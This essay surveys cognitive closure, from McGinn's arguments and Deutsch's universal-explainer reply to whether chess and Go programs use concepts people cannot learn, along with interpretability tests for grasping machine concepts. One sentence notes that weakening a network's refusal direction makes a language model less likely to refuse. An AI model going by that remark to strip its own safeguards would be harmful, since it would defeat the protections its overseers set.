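# Cognitive closure and machine concepts beyond human grasp

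## What does it mean for a concept to be beyond human grasp?

A mind is cognitively closed to a concept if it cannot form that concept, no matter how long it studies or how well others teach it. The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the idea of cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) and argued that human minds are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. Others, including the physicist David Deutsch, hold that people can in principle understand anything that any mind can. Both sides long had to argue from examples like monkeys and bats, because nobody had met a thinker who clearly outdid people. Chess and Go programs now outplay every human, and nobody taught the best of them how. It is therefore now a practical question whether such systems compute with concepts that people could learn and, if not, what prevents people from learning them.

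### Having a concept

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives three main answers: a mental representation, something like a word in an inner language; an ability; or an abstract object, the meaning of a word rather than anything in a person's head. The ability view is the most useful here because we can test for an ability. On that view, having the concept CAT might mean being able to tell cats from everything else and to draw certain inferences about them. Someone who sorts animals flawlessly into cats and non-cats but doesn't know that cats need food or that kittens grow into cats has at best half of the concept.

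The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a related approach, on which a concept is a body of information that a thinker uses to classify things and draw inferences. On this working account, someone has a concept if they can sort new cases correctly and draw the right inferences from the result. The cases have to be new because familiar ones could be sorted from a memorised list. Many theorists also want concepts to recombine freely. Under this requirement, known as the generality constraint, anyone who can think that the cat is asleep and that the dog is hungry should also be able to think that the cat is hungry.

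The debate about cognitive closure requires only that the idea of a concept nobody can have be coherent, and it is coherent on two different accounts of concepts. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke defines a concept by what a thinker would have to do to possess it, and there may be some conditions that no thinker ever meets. He argues against identifying concepts with mental representations, because a concept in nobody's head would then seem to be a contradiction. Defenders of mental representations reply that a type of representation can exist without any instance of it, much as there are possible words that nobody has spoken.

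### Networks, features and superhuman play

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. An input, such as a chess position, is encoded as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network turns the list into a new one by multiplying, adding and applying a simple fixed rule, and the last list is the output, for instance a score for every legal move. The numbers in between are called activations. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them to improve the results. People therefore "specify how models learn, but not what they learn" (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Anyone with access can read every weight exactly and still have no idea why the network scores one move higher than another.

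Interpretability is the study of how a trained system computes its outputs, in terms that people can understand. Much of it is a search for features, the variables that a network computes with. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, which researchers have to posit before they can look for them. Single units of the network are usually poor candidates because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers more often look for a direction in the space of activations, a fixed weighted sum of many units. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the presence of a concept and that changing the feature change what the network does. For example, researchers can make a language model more or less likely to refuse a request by strengthening or weakening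 the direction that governs refusal.

A system is superhuman in a domain if it performs better there than the best people do, even if it can do nothing else. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is stronger than any grandmaster but can only play board games. Superhuman performance is easy to check in chess because the Elo rating puts people and programs on one scale, on which a player 400 points ahead should score about 91 percent. But superhuman play does not by itself show that a program has a concept people lack. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives three possible sources of superhuman play: computing power, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people do not possess. A program that wins by checking millions more positions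 than its opponent might use only concepts that people already have.

### Four cases that are easy to confuse

People can have a concept without having a word for it. English has no single word for NOCTURNAL ANIMALS THAT LIVE IN TREES, but any reader of English can immediately use the concept to sort animals and draw inferences. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give the example of the Dutch word "gezelligheid", a certain warmth and cosiness in company, which other languages can express only at length. Russian requires its speakers to choose between separate words for lighter and darker blue, while English uses one word for both. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, sensibly conclude that having a word and having a representation are separate matters. When only the word is missing, people can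 remove the inconvenience by coining one.

Other concepts are within human grasp, but nobody has learned them yet. In Newton's day, no one had the concept of an electron because the experiments and theory that lead to it did not exist. Once they did, ordinary students could learn it in a term.

A concept could also be learnable in principle but take more time to learn than anyone has. For example, a part of a network with 40 units, each either on or off, has 2^40 possible states, about 1.1 trillion, and any set of those states counts as a property the network could have. If the set follows no pattern, the only full definition is a list with a yes or a no for every state. Each entry is easy to read, but reading them all at one per second would take about 35,000 years. Pierucci and colleagues point out that N states allow 2^N properties, and that listing the states defines each property in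 principle, but the list may be too long for any science to use. They add that most of these properties are junk. A property matters only if the network reliably tracks it and uses it, and how many of the useful ones are this unwieldy is an empirical question.

In McGinn's definition, a type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. More time or a better teacher would not help. Closure is relative to a kind of mind, so monkeys presumably cannot grasp the property of being an electron, but humans can. Closure does not make a property less real, since electrons do not depend on what monkeys can think. McGinn holds that a man born blind cannot grasp the concept of a visual experience of red, and that no human can conceive of what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes. His claim about the blind man covers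 only the experience of the colour. A blind man with a light meter can still sort red things from green ones and draw many correct inferences about them.

These cases are hard to tell apart from the outside. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, a top Go player, the program AlphaGo surprised commentators with its 37th move. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a general concept people have yet to understand may have motivated the move. The commentators' surprise is consistent with a concept that someone might learn within a year, a pattern so sprawling that it would take several lifetimes to absorb, or a concept that no human mind could form.

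### Human and machine concepts

Schut and colleagues represent human and machine knowledge as two overlapping sets. H contains what humans know, including their concepts and the skills that go with them, and M contains the same for a machine. The overlap, M∩H, is substantial. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be decoded from the network with good accuracy, although AlphaZero was not trained on human games. H−M contains what only people know. For a chess program, that would include nearly everything outside chess, such as the Dutch concept of "gezelligheid". M−H contains what only the machine knows.

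Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw almost the same diagram, with C_M for the machine's concepts and C_H for human ones. Within the concepts that the machine has and humans don't, they mark off a smaller set of alien concepts, C_A (C_A ⊂ C_M \ C_H). An alien concept is one that matters to the system's computation and that humans cannot come to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that networks contain few or no such concepts, a view they call explanatory optimism, but this is a conjecture for which they offer no argument.

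Their wording varies slightly. In one place alien concepts are fundamentally "incomprehensible to humans", and in another they are "effectively untranslatable" into human terms. But a concept can resist translation and still be learnable, as when a toddler learns "red" because adults keep pointing at red things. The word "effectively" also lets in concepts that could be translated, but only with too much effort. The stricter reading is preferable because only it makes an alien concept a case of cognitive closure. Usage also varies across the literature. Hewitt and colleagues call AlphaZero's chess concepts "alien, but learnable", which is a contradiction on the strict definition; they mean that the concepts were unfamiliar. The "xeno-representations" of Pierucci and colleagues are distinctions in a model for which no adequate human concept is available, which leaves open whether people could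 acquire one.

A concept outside the human set H is not necessarily alien, because H is only what people know at present, and it grows. The electron was once outside it. Schut and colleagues tried to expand H deliberately. They searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts better represented in its own games than in human games, and showed examples of them to four of the world's top grandmasters. All four then found more of AlphaZero's moves in new positions than they had before the lesson. The researchers call this a proof of concept because there were so few participants, and they concede that some of the gain may have come from the players being more willing to look for odd moves. But if a player learned even one of those concepts from AlphaZero, that concept was in M−H and was not alien.

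### Predicting concept 23

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of whether a person has grasped a machine concept. It defines a machine concept broadly, as any property whose value for a given input is fixed by some function of the machine. Examples include "the machine refuses to answer", "neuron 1383 fires" and a hypothetical "superhuman chess concept 23".

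Suppose a program has concept 23 and can teach it. The program shows a player positions in which the concept is present and quizzes the player to find mistakes. It then presents a new position x. The program's function f gives the true value, c = f(x), and the player gives a guess, ĉ. By this measure, a person understands concept 23 to the extent that their guesses match the true values over many new positions. The score needs a baseline, because if the concept is present in only five positions out of a hundred, a player who has learned nothing can be right 95 percent of the time by always answering "absent".

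The proposal is related to an older idea in interpretability research, simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how well a person can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations. Sometimes researchers suspect that a concept is there but cannot read off its value, so they cannot query f. Kim and colleagues would then judge by results, checking whether the player's Elo rating goes up.

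One advantage of the test is that a person can pass it without defining the concept. Schut and colleagues admit that it is unclear exactly what unites the positions belonging to one of AlphaZero's concepts, even when a grandmaster got better at solving them. The grandmaster may still have grasped the concept. Native speakers struggle to state the rules they follow when they speak, but few people would conclude that they don't know their own language.

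Still, a player could pass such a test without understanding the concept, because prediction requires only sorting cases, and having a concept also involves drawing inferences from it. A player might recognize concept 23 every time without knowing what plan it calls for or how the opponent should respond. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), an experiment that mainly measured this kind of prediction, treats it as one of several abilities that make up understanding. Kim and colleagues themselves describe such tests as proxies, arguing that nobody can evaluate a learner's mental model directly.

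The player may also be following a different rule that happens to give the same answers. If concept 23 nearly always occurs with a black pawn on h6, a player who only looks for the pawn will score highly. Removing the pawn and asking again, a test researchers call counterfactual simulation, catches many such shortcuts but not all. For this reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that reproduces a network's outputs from one that matches the steps by which the network reaches them. Two concepts can differ even if they apply to exactly the same cases. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" refer to the same man, but a reader can learn something from being told so.

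A player with a laptop and the network's weights could compute f for any position and score 100 percent without understanding concept 23 any better than before. Hewitt and colleagues observe that researchers already have this kind of access to the networks they study, and that nobody considers it enough for understanding. The test therefore needs a rule about which aids the learner may use. A notebook seems harmless, unlike a copy of the network, but it is not obvious where to draw the line between them.

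The computer scientist Donald Michie set a more demanding standard. He called a machine learner "ultra-strong" only if it could teach people what it had learned, so that they measurably improved. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) builds on this, proposing that the strongest test is whether people can afterwards solve problems, make predictions or design experiments that were previously beyond them. For concept 23, that would mean playing such positions better, and perhaps steering the game towards them on purpose. A player who did this without the machine's help would have met both halves of the working account, so concept 23 would not be alien.

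We can infer much less from a person's failure to learn a concept than from their success. A grandmaster who still fails a test on a chess program's concept after a week of lessons may have had poor examples, may have needed ten years, or may have a mind that cannot form the concept. The score would be the same in each case, so a claim of cognitive closure also needs an argument about how human minds form concepts.

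## Why would some concepts be closed to human minds?

The best-known argument that human minds cannot form certain concepts is in McGinn's 1989 paper on how conscious states, such as a pain or an experience of yellow, can depend on the activity of brain cells. McGinn holds that the link between mind and brain seems miraculous only because people cannot form a concept of the natural property that explains it.

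### The Humean mind

McGinn starts from the biological point that minds, like bodies, evolved and differ in what they can do. A monkey may be able to understand something that a rat cannot. Nobody disputes that the senses are limited, since no species can perceive every property of the things around it without instruments. McGinn thinks the ability to form concepts is limited too. He defines closure in terms of a mind's "concept-forming procedures", so saying that a mind is closed to something is a claim about how that mind gets its concepts.

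McGinn illustrates this with an imaginary "Humean mind", named after the 18th-century philosopher David Hume, who held that all our ideas are copies of things we have perceived. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about people, but he suggests that dogs and monkeys may have minds like this. A Humean mind could form concepts of heat and pressure but not of a molecule, because it never perceives one. Suppose it heats gas in a sealed container and notices that the pressure rises with the temperature. It can wonder why, but it can never work out that the molecules are moving faster and hitting the walls harder.

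So a mind may notice a problem without being able to form the concepts that would solve it. The Humean mind might decide that gases are magical, but there is nothing odd about gases. McGinn suspects that people are in the same position with consciousness. Human minds aren't Humean, but they must work on some principles, and nothing guarantees that those principles suit every problem people can notice.

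A closed concept need not be complicated. Consciousness appeared early in evolution, well before language, so McGinn expects its explanation to be simpler than many that people already have. Closed concepts therefore differ from patterns so large that they would take thousands of years to read, and so more intelligence wouldn't help. McGinn says our descendants could have far larger brains and still fail if they kept forming their concepts in the same way.

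### Looking inward and looking at the brain

The Humean mind shows at most that closure is possible. McGinn also wants to show that people are closed to the property that explains consciousness, which he calls P. He first argues that P exists. Life arose from lifeless matter through natural processes, and he thinks consciousness must have a natural explanation too, whether or not people can find it. He then considers the two ways people might look for P.

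Through introspection, a person in pain knows directly what the pain is like, but however carefully they attend to it, they won't discover how it depends on their neurons. Analysing the concept of pain won't reveal this either, just as biologists couldn't have learned how life arises from matter by reflecting on the word "life".

McGinn also argues that people could not understand a theory of how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation. They would need every concept in the theory, including the concept of that experience, and they can have that concept only if they can have the experience, which they can't. The philosopher Robert Kirk objected that it is unfair to expect a theory to give its readers an experience. *On Understanding a Theory on Conscious Experiences* replies that McGinn doesn't expect this, since a theory may explain the bat's experience and still be unintelligible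 to people. The paper also notes that the argument cannot be extended to human consciousness, because people do have concepts of their own experiences. De Léon (1995), in *The Limits of Thought and the Mind–Body Problem*, adds that a theory of consciousness in general might require only the concept of being conscious, which people also have.

The other way to look for P is to study the brain. A surgeon looking at a living brain sees its shape, colour and texture but not what the patient is feeling. McGinn says this is because the senses present things as laid out in space, and no spatial arrangement of parts seems able to explain an experience. He doubts that anyone can imagine a visible property of the brain that would make its link to consciousness clear.

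Scientists also infer the existence of things they cannot perceive, so McGinn has to show that inference fails as well. He suggests that we form theoretical concepts by extending what we observe. For example, we think of molecules by imagining smaller versions of ordinary objects. Smaller versions of the things we see in the brain would explain consciousness no better than the originals do. Even if scientists could form concepts more freely, McGinn argues, they would introduce only those they needed to explain their data. Physical events in the brain have physical explanations, so scientists would never need to mention consciousness or the property that explains it.

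McGinn's account of how we form theoretical concepts is the weakest part of the case. Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals*, points out that physicists and chemists did not arrive at concepts such as energy, spin and valence through spatial analogies. De Léon observes that the account is close to the Humean one McGinn rejects, and that our failure to imagine a suitable property may only mean that we lack a theory. McGinn grants that mathematical concepts don't seem to depend on perception or introspection, and suggests that a mind that formed all its concepts this way might easily solve the problem. But people can already form concepts this way, at least for numbers, and he doesn't show that this ability could never help them solve it.

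McGinn's argument also considers only what scientists could infer from purely physical data, whereas a researcher who compares brain scans with people's reports of pain is trying to explain a correlation between brain activity and pain. McGinn can hardly object to combining the two sources, because he argues elsewhere in the paper that people can understand a connection between two things even if they know each through a different faculty, such as touch and sight.

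### Understanding things by their parts

McGinn later proposed a more general account of how people understand things, which he called CALM, for "Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings" (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017, *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*). In his view, people understand a subject by finding its basic elements and the rules for combining them. Linguists can explain an endless variety of sentences in terms of words and a limited set of rules, and McGinn thinks physics and mathematics work in a similar way. He claims that consciousness, the self and free will don't. Brain cells combine to make larger pieces of brain, but he sees no rule by which they combine into an experience.

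If the conjecture were correct, it would be more useful than the 1989 argument because it would apply to any subject. People could grasp anything they could build up from simpler elements by rules, but they could grasp nothing else, in a machine or elsewhere. But McGinn admits that the conjecture is highly speculative, and Pérez finds little to support it. Even if human reason does work this way, she says, nothing shows that it is the only way people can think. She also asks why people could replace their everyday concepts in physics and linguistics but would never be able to do so in psychology.

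Pérez also suspects an inconsistency. McGinn insists that there is nothing special about consciousness itself, only about the human mind, yet here he seems to attribute the difficulty to the nature of consciousness, which doesn't break down into parts. This objection is less convincing, because a process could be entirely natural and still lack the form that human reasoning requires. The difficulty would then lie in the mismatch between the process and human reasoning.

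### Chomsky, Fodor and Nagel

McGinn took much of this view from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished problems, which people can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they can't. What counts as a mystery depends on the kind of mind trying to understand it. Pérez's example is a theorem in geometry, which is a mystery to a cockroach but not to a person.

Chomsky's reason for expecting mysteries comes from his work on language. He holds that children learn human languages so readily because they are born with a language faculty that has definite properties, and that the same properties make other possible languages unlearnable for them. On this view, a mind's limits and its abilities have the same source. McGinn applies the idea to consciousness, suggesting that whatever helps people understand matter in motion may also keep them from understanding experience well. He may be right,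 but the example of language doesn't establish it, because a linguist might still work out on paper the grammar of a language that children can't learn.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the term "epistemic boundedness" for the idea that the structure of a mind limits what it can know. He also argued that learning cannot produce genuinely new concepts. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he described perception and language as the work of modules, specialised systems that each handle one kind of information and cannot draw on the rest of what a person knows. Vlerick and Boudry count him among those who think some truths will always be beyond us. Pérez reads his pessimism more narrowly. Fodor thought that much of our thinking, including scientific reasoning, is not modular and that psychologists would never explain it in computational terms. In her view, this doesn't commit him to the claim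 that there is a subject people cannot understand at all.

Thomas Nagel, whose essay on what it is like to be a bat supplied McGinn's example, argues in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there may be things people could never conceive. In a passage of *Mind and Cosmos* that The Marginalian (2012) quotes, he again suggests that the truth may be beyond us because of "our intrinsic cognitive limitations". Yet Nagel was more hopeful than McGinn about the mind–body problem. He speculated that people might develop an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences that doesn't depend on having had them. McGinn thinks this would leave out what needs explaining. Someone can therefore believe that some concepts are closed to people and still reject the best-known example, the mind–body problem.

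### What the comparison with animals supports

The simplest argument for closure is that other animals have it. Boudry (2017), in *Are there "mysteries" that will forever baffle us?*, summarises but rejects the argument from McGinn's camp that since a dog will never understand prime numbers or polyphonic music, there must be things that people will never understand either. This argument gives some support to the claim that some concepts are closed to people, but almost none to the claim that any particular concept is.

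*On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (Demircioglu, 2016) compares McGinn's argument to one by the philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought there might be life on other planets because, like the Earth, they have moons and receive light from the sun. Similarities like these can make a hypothesis worth taking seriously, but they can't establish it. In McGinn's case, the similarity is that human and animal minds both evolved. Deutsch would reply that people differ from other animals in the respect that matters, because they can create explanations without limit.

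In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, the physicist David Wolpert (2022) uses the comparison with other species to estimate the chance that humans have all the abilities needed to understand the physical world completely. He lists every other species that has ever lived and notes that each lacks some of these abilities, which leaves humans as the only unknown case. He then applies Laplace's rule of succession, under which, after n cases with the same outcome, the probability that the next case will also have that outcome is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With a billion species on the list, the chance that humans are an exception would be about one in a billion.

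Wolpert rightly calls this argument crude. The rule treats humans as one more species sampled from the same population, although he himself argues that no other species has developed science and mathematics as people have. If we left out the data on humans, the same calculation would wrongly imply that people almost certainly can't do long division.

His argument from evolution is better. Brains use a great deal of energy for their weight, so natural selection should not preserve mental abilities that bring no benefit. If a complete understanding of nature requires an ability that neither helped our ancestors survive nor was a by-product of one that did, we should expect people to lack it. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn similarly describes omniscience as "just too expensive". He adds that closure is "de facto not de jure", meaning that it results from our biology and not from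 any law of logic. People would still be unable to overcome it by studying harder.

It is hard to know how far the by-products extend. Our ancestors had no use for quantum mechanics, but people discovered it with abilities that evolved for other purposes. Wolpert regards this as a puzzle in its own right, and until someone solves it, we can't infer from the energy brains need where human understanding stops.

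Even if the argument from animals were convincing, we still wouldn't know which concepts are closed to us. Knowing that a dog can't understand prime numbers doesn't help anyone decide whether people can understand consciousness, or concept 23 in a chess program. De Léon suggests working out what a solution would require and then checking whether human minds can supply it, but he says it is hard to see how anyone could do this if the solution is beyond them.

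People can refer to something without having a concept of its nature. McGinn (2021), in *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re*, points out that bat experience exists all around us and affects us, so we can single it out even though we lack the concept of it. We can likewise use "P" to refer to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. Being able to name something is therefore not evidence of whether we could come to understand it.

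### Can people ask a question whose answer they could never grasp?

The Humean mind understands a question about gases but can't understand the answer. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel object that the animal cases are not examples of this. A monkey can't grasp what an electron is, but it can't ask about electrons either, whereas people can ask about consciousness. Demircioglu quotes Kriegel's general principle: "Understanding a question is thus necessarily coupled with understanding its possible answers." Someone who asks who broke the window already knows that the answer will be a person and could understand any name they were given.

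Dennett makes a related point with an imaginary library that contains every possible book. One of its books must be the best account of consciousness that anyone could write in short, grammatical English sentences. He asks why people couldn't understand the whole book if they can understand every sentence in it.

Kriegel's principle is plausible for questions about windows, where the person asking already has the concepts that the answer will contain. It is less plausible for questions whose answers require a new concept. People wondered what caused the plague long before anyone had the concept of a bacterium. To ask the question, they only needed to know that they were looking for whatever made people ill. They later formed the concept through other abilities, which they didn't acquire by asking. A Humean mind could have asked the same question and never found the answer.

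Demircioglu defends McGinn in a similar way. He argues that to understand a question about a property, a person only needs some way to think of the property, such as "the property that physicists call space–time". People can also ask what it is like to be a bat, though many philosophers think people will never know the answer. The example would not persuade Dennett, who would deny that it involves anything people cannot know.

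Kriegel accepts that people may be ignorant of some things in principle. He objects only to the idea of problems that people can state but could never solve. If he is right, closure might still apply to questions that nobody can ask, a possibility that McGinn considers in *Interrogative Closure*. People would not find those subjects mysterious because they would not know there was anything to explain. McGinn takes the feeling of mystery as a sign of closure, but in that case it would suggest that a subject is not closed.

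A person can understand every sentence in an explanation and still not follow it. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) describes a child who knows the rules of chess and watches a player resign. The winner explains how they would have forced checkmate in four moves and demonstrates it on the board. The child knows what a king and a move are but cannot follow the explanation, and tests suggest that the child never will. The example shows that having all the right concepts may not be enough. It doesn't show that any concept is closed, because the child already has the concepts the explanation uses.

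### Would we recognise a way of thinking that we could not translate?

The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of concepts wholly beyond our own makes sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973), he considers the claim that different groups of people might organise their experience in ways that cannot be translated into each other's languages. He says that a conceptual scheme different from ours would be a set of beliefs that were "largely true but not translatable", and argues that we do not understand what it would be for such beliefs to be true.

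Davidson's reason comes from the logician Alfred Tarski's account of truth. An English speaker can state what would make the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" true by saying that it is true if and only if snow is white. The words "snow is white" translate the German sentence. Davidson argues that if no translation were possible, we could not say what it would take for the sentence to be true. He also holds that we work out what people believe partly from what causes their beliefs. Lepore (1998) explains in *Conceptual schemes* that an interpreter who succeeds in this will find that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and mostly similar to the interpreter's own.

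Nagel replies with a thought experiment about people whose mental age remains nine all their lives. We can understand some truths that these people cannot. If one of them supposed that there were facts nobody like them could ever grasp, they would be right. There could also be beings who understand truths that we never could, and then we would be right if we supposed the same about ourselves. Nagel concludes that people can use general concepts like "exists" and "is true" to make sense of the idea of something they could never conceive.

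Edward thinks this reply is incomplete. Nagel explains why it is natural to believe that some things are beyond us, but he does not address Davidson's reason for doubting it, which is the connection between truth and translation. Edward's answer uses the chess example. Even if every truth could be translated into English, there might be translations that no human could follow, just as the child could not follow the explanation of the checkmate. Davidson can therefore accept that some things are beyond our understanding while denying that any truth is beyond our language.

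This reconciles Davidson with limits on what people can understand, but not with concepts that are closed to them. If any truth can be put into our language, the words for it must be available to us. Davidson's argument is therefore the more serious threat to McGinn. It less clearly applies to a chess program, since it concerns speakers and their beliefs. A program that keeps winning gives evidence that it is tracking something in the game, even if it produces no true statements, and people can check that it wins without translating anything.

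### True theories that nobody finds intelligible

Vlerick and Boudry accept that people may be permanently baffled by consciousness but deny that this makes them cognitively closed to its explanation. They distinguish two kinds of closure. Representational closure means that people cannot in principle produce a true theory of something. Psychological closure means that people cannot in principle grasp a theory intuitively, even if it is true and they already have it. They think McGinn provides evidence of psychological closure but concludes that people are representationally closed, because "understanding" can mean either having a true theory or feeling that it makes sense.

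A person or animal can be in any of four predicaments:

| | The mind can grasp the theory intuitively | The mind cannot grasp the theory intuitively |
|---|---|---|
| **A true theory is within reach** | People and the theory that the Earth moves around the sun | People and quantum superposition, on which a particle can be in two places at once |
| **No true theory is within reach** | A mind that grasps Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy but could never produce the true theory | A dog and the properties of electrons |

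The astronomy examples show that people can grasp a theory intuitively even when it is false, as they did with Ptolemy's system. Astronomers eventually found the true theory, so it was not closed to human minds. The example in the table therefore supposes a mind that could never find it. According to McGinn, philosophers who think they have explained consciousness are in this position, because the theory they understand is the wrong one. The idea that the Earth moves once seemed absurd, so a theory that defies intuition today may later become intuitive.

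Quantum superposition is the most important case for Vlerick and Boudry. Physicists can use Schrödinger's equation to accurately describe how particles behave, even if nobody can picture a particle in two places at once. If that difficulty is permanent, people are psychologically closed to the theory but not representationally closed to what it describes. Vlerick and Boudry suggest that the same could happen with consciousness. Scientists might find and thoroughly test the correct theory, but everyone might still find it baffling.

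Their criticism fits one part of McGinn's argument well. When he challenges readers to imagine a property of the brain that would remove the mystery, he is relying on their bafflement, which is a poor guide to what scientists can discover. But if his claim about how scientists form theoretical concepts were correct, nobody could produce the true theory in the first place, and people would be representationally closed to P. McGinn also thinks the mystery would disappear if people received P "on a plate, as a gift from God", so he doesn't simply confuse the two kinds of closure. However, his account of concept formation is too weak to establish the kind he needs.

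On the working account of concepts, a physicist who can apply superposition to new cases and draw the right conclusions has the concept, however strange it seems. So would a chess player who could recognise concept 23 and play accordingly, even if they never felt that it made sense. But someone who copied out Schrödinger's equation without knowing how to use it would not have the concept, because Vlerick and Boudry require a connected set of commitments that fits the facts.

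Vlerick and Boudry argue that to prove people are closed to something, a philosopher would have to show that it is beyond all possible future science, not just present science. McGinn has not done this for consciousness, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown the human mind to be open to everything, either. Closure also depends largely on which procedures count as available to the mind. Physicists relied on written mathematics and laboratory instruments to develop quantum mechanics, and a mind that can keep adding to its tools may not have the fixed limits that McGinn's argument requires.

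## Can people understand anything, given enough time and tools?

David Deutsch thinks they can. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that a person can in principle understand any explanation that any other mind can, whether extraterrestrial or machine. Deutsch (2019) writes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can". An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would be a machine that thinks as generally as a person does. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he told Patel that his argument has two halves, one about the brain as hardware and the other about the explanations a mind can reach with it.

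### Brains as universal computers

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time, by following a fixed table of rules. One such machine might add numbers and another might sort words. Turing showed that a single machine could do the work of all the others. It reads a description of another machine from the tape and carries out that machine's steps, so a new job requires only a new description. A system is Turing-complete if, with enough memory and time, it can carry out any computation that any computer can.

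Very simple parts are enough for this. Engineers can build every other logical operation out of a single one called NAND, which gives 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Deutsch told Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, that manufacturers used to design special electronics for washing machines but now find it cheaper to put in a general-purpose chip and program it.

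A person with a pencil and enough paper can also follow Turing's rules, so brains are Turing-complete in the same loose sense as laptops. Neither fully meets the definition, which assumes unlimited memory. Deutsch accepts this, but says his laptop behaves exactly like a universal machine as long as it doesn't break down or run out of memory. He concludes that brains can differ from other computers only in speed and memory, and that people can add both. If engineers built a computer that thought faster than a brain, people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

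A participant in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion of his work, objects that limits of quantity amount to limits of quality, because a finite memory restricts which theories a person can hold. This is true of any person at any moment, but more memory would help, so the limit isn't cognitive closure.

### Martin Rees and the missing faculty

In the second half of the argument, Deutsch answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees. In *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, Rees (2014) argues against the belief stated in the title. He suggests that some aspects of reality may be intelligible only to "some post-human intellect", just as Euclid's geometry is beyond other primates. In a lecture abstract, Rees adds that human brains may be unable to grasp some concepts "even computer-aided", so giving people faster computers doesn't meet his objection.

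As Deutsch explained the idea to Patel, the extraterrestrials would have special hardware adapted to concepts that people lack. He replied that such hardware could only be another computer. Suppose someone is born without the part of the brain that makes people capable of love. That part normally communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device could compute which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust, so a person fitted with it could feel love. Deutsch thinks a similar device would work for mathematical insight, or for whatever faculty the extraterrestrials use to understand things beyond quantum mechanics.

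This reply assumes that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, which Patel says is now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. If the extraterrestrials' faculty did something no computer could do, the device would not work. Nobody has found a physical process that no computer could simulate, so the assumption is reasonable.

*David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes a passage from Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) in which he argues against Rees. If people lack only speed or memory, Deutsch says, computers can make up for it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something that no automation could supply, Rees is in effect claiming that the world is not explicable. Deutsch calls this "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural" and says that we might as well have kept the Greek myths.

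The second part of the dilemma is unconvincing because something can have an entirely natural explanation that certain minds can't grasp, as McGinn's example of a Humean mind shows.

Deutsch has a better argument: anyone who calls something impossible must explain why. Without that rule, he told Patel, he could claim that a robot with a prepared script had replaced Patel a minute earlier. Mathematicians have met this standard by proving that some propositions are undecidable. Even a limit like that needn't prevent understanding. If the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still call it f(x) and study its properties.

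The only reason Rees gives is that human brains evolved to cope with life on the African savannah. The science journalist John Horgan thinks that is enough. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, he writes that natural selection designed people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. Yet people understand a good deal about black holes. Like Wolpert's argument from evolution, Horgan's argument makes a limit unsurprising without showing where it is.

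### Running a program and understanding it

Rees also anticipates the argument from computers and replies that "being computable isn't the same as being conceptually graspable". His example is the Mandelbrot set. To test whether a number c belongs to it, one starts with 0, then repeatedly squares the result and adds c. If c is 1, the results are 1, 2, 5, 26 and so on, growing without limit, so 1 is not in the set. If c is −1, they alternate between −1 and 0, so −1 is in it. When a computer applies this rule to complex numbers, which correspond to points on a plane, it draws an endlessly intricate shape that nobody could have pictured from the rule.

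The example supports Rees less than he thinks. People could follow the rule from the start, but they couldn't picture the set. Once computers had drawn it, people could see it, and mathematicians went on to prove things about it, for instance that it is a single connected piece.

His general point is still right, as a more extreme case shows. To compute a large language model's output by hand, a person would have to do one multiplication per weight for every word fragment the model produces. If the model had a trillion weights and the person did one multiplication a second with no breaks, the first fragment would take about 31,700 years. A sentence of 20 fragments would take more than 600,000 years.

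With enough time, the person would get the right answer, but they would only know that they had multiplied and added many numbers. If the fragment came from a Chinese sentence, they wouldn't need to know any Chinese, or even that the numbers had anything to do with language.

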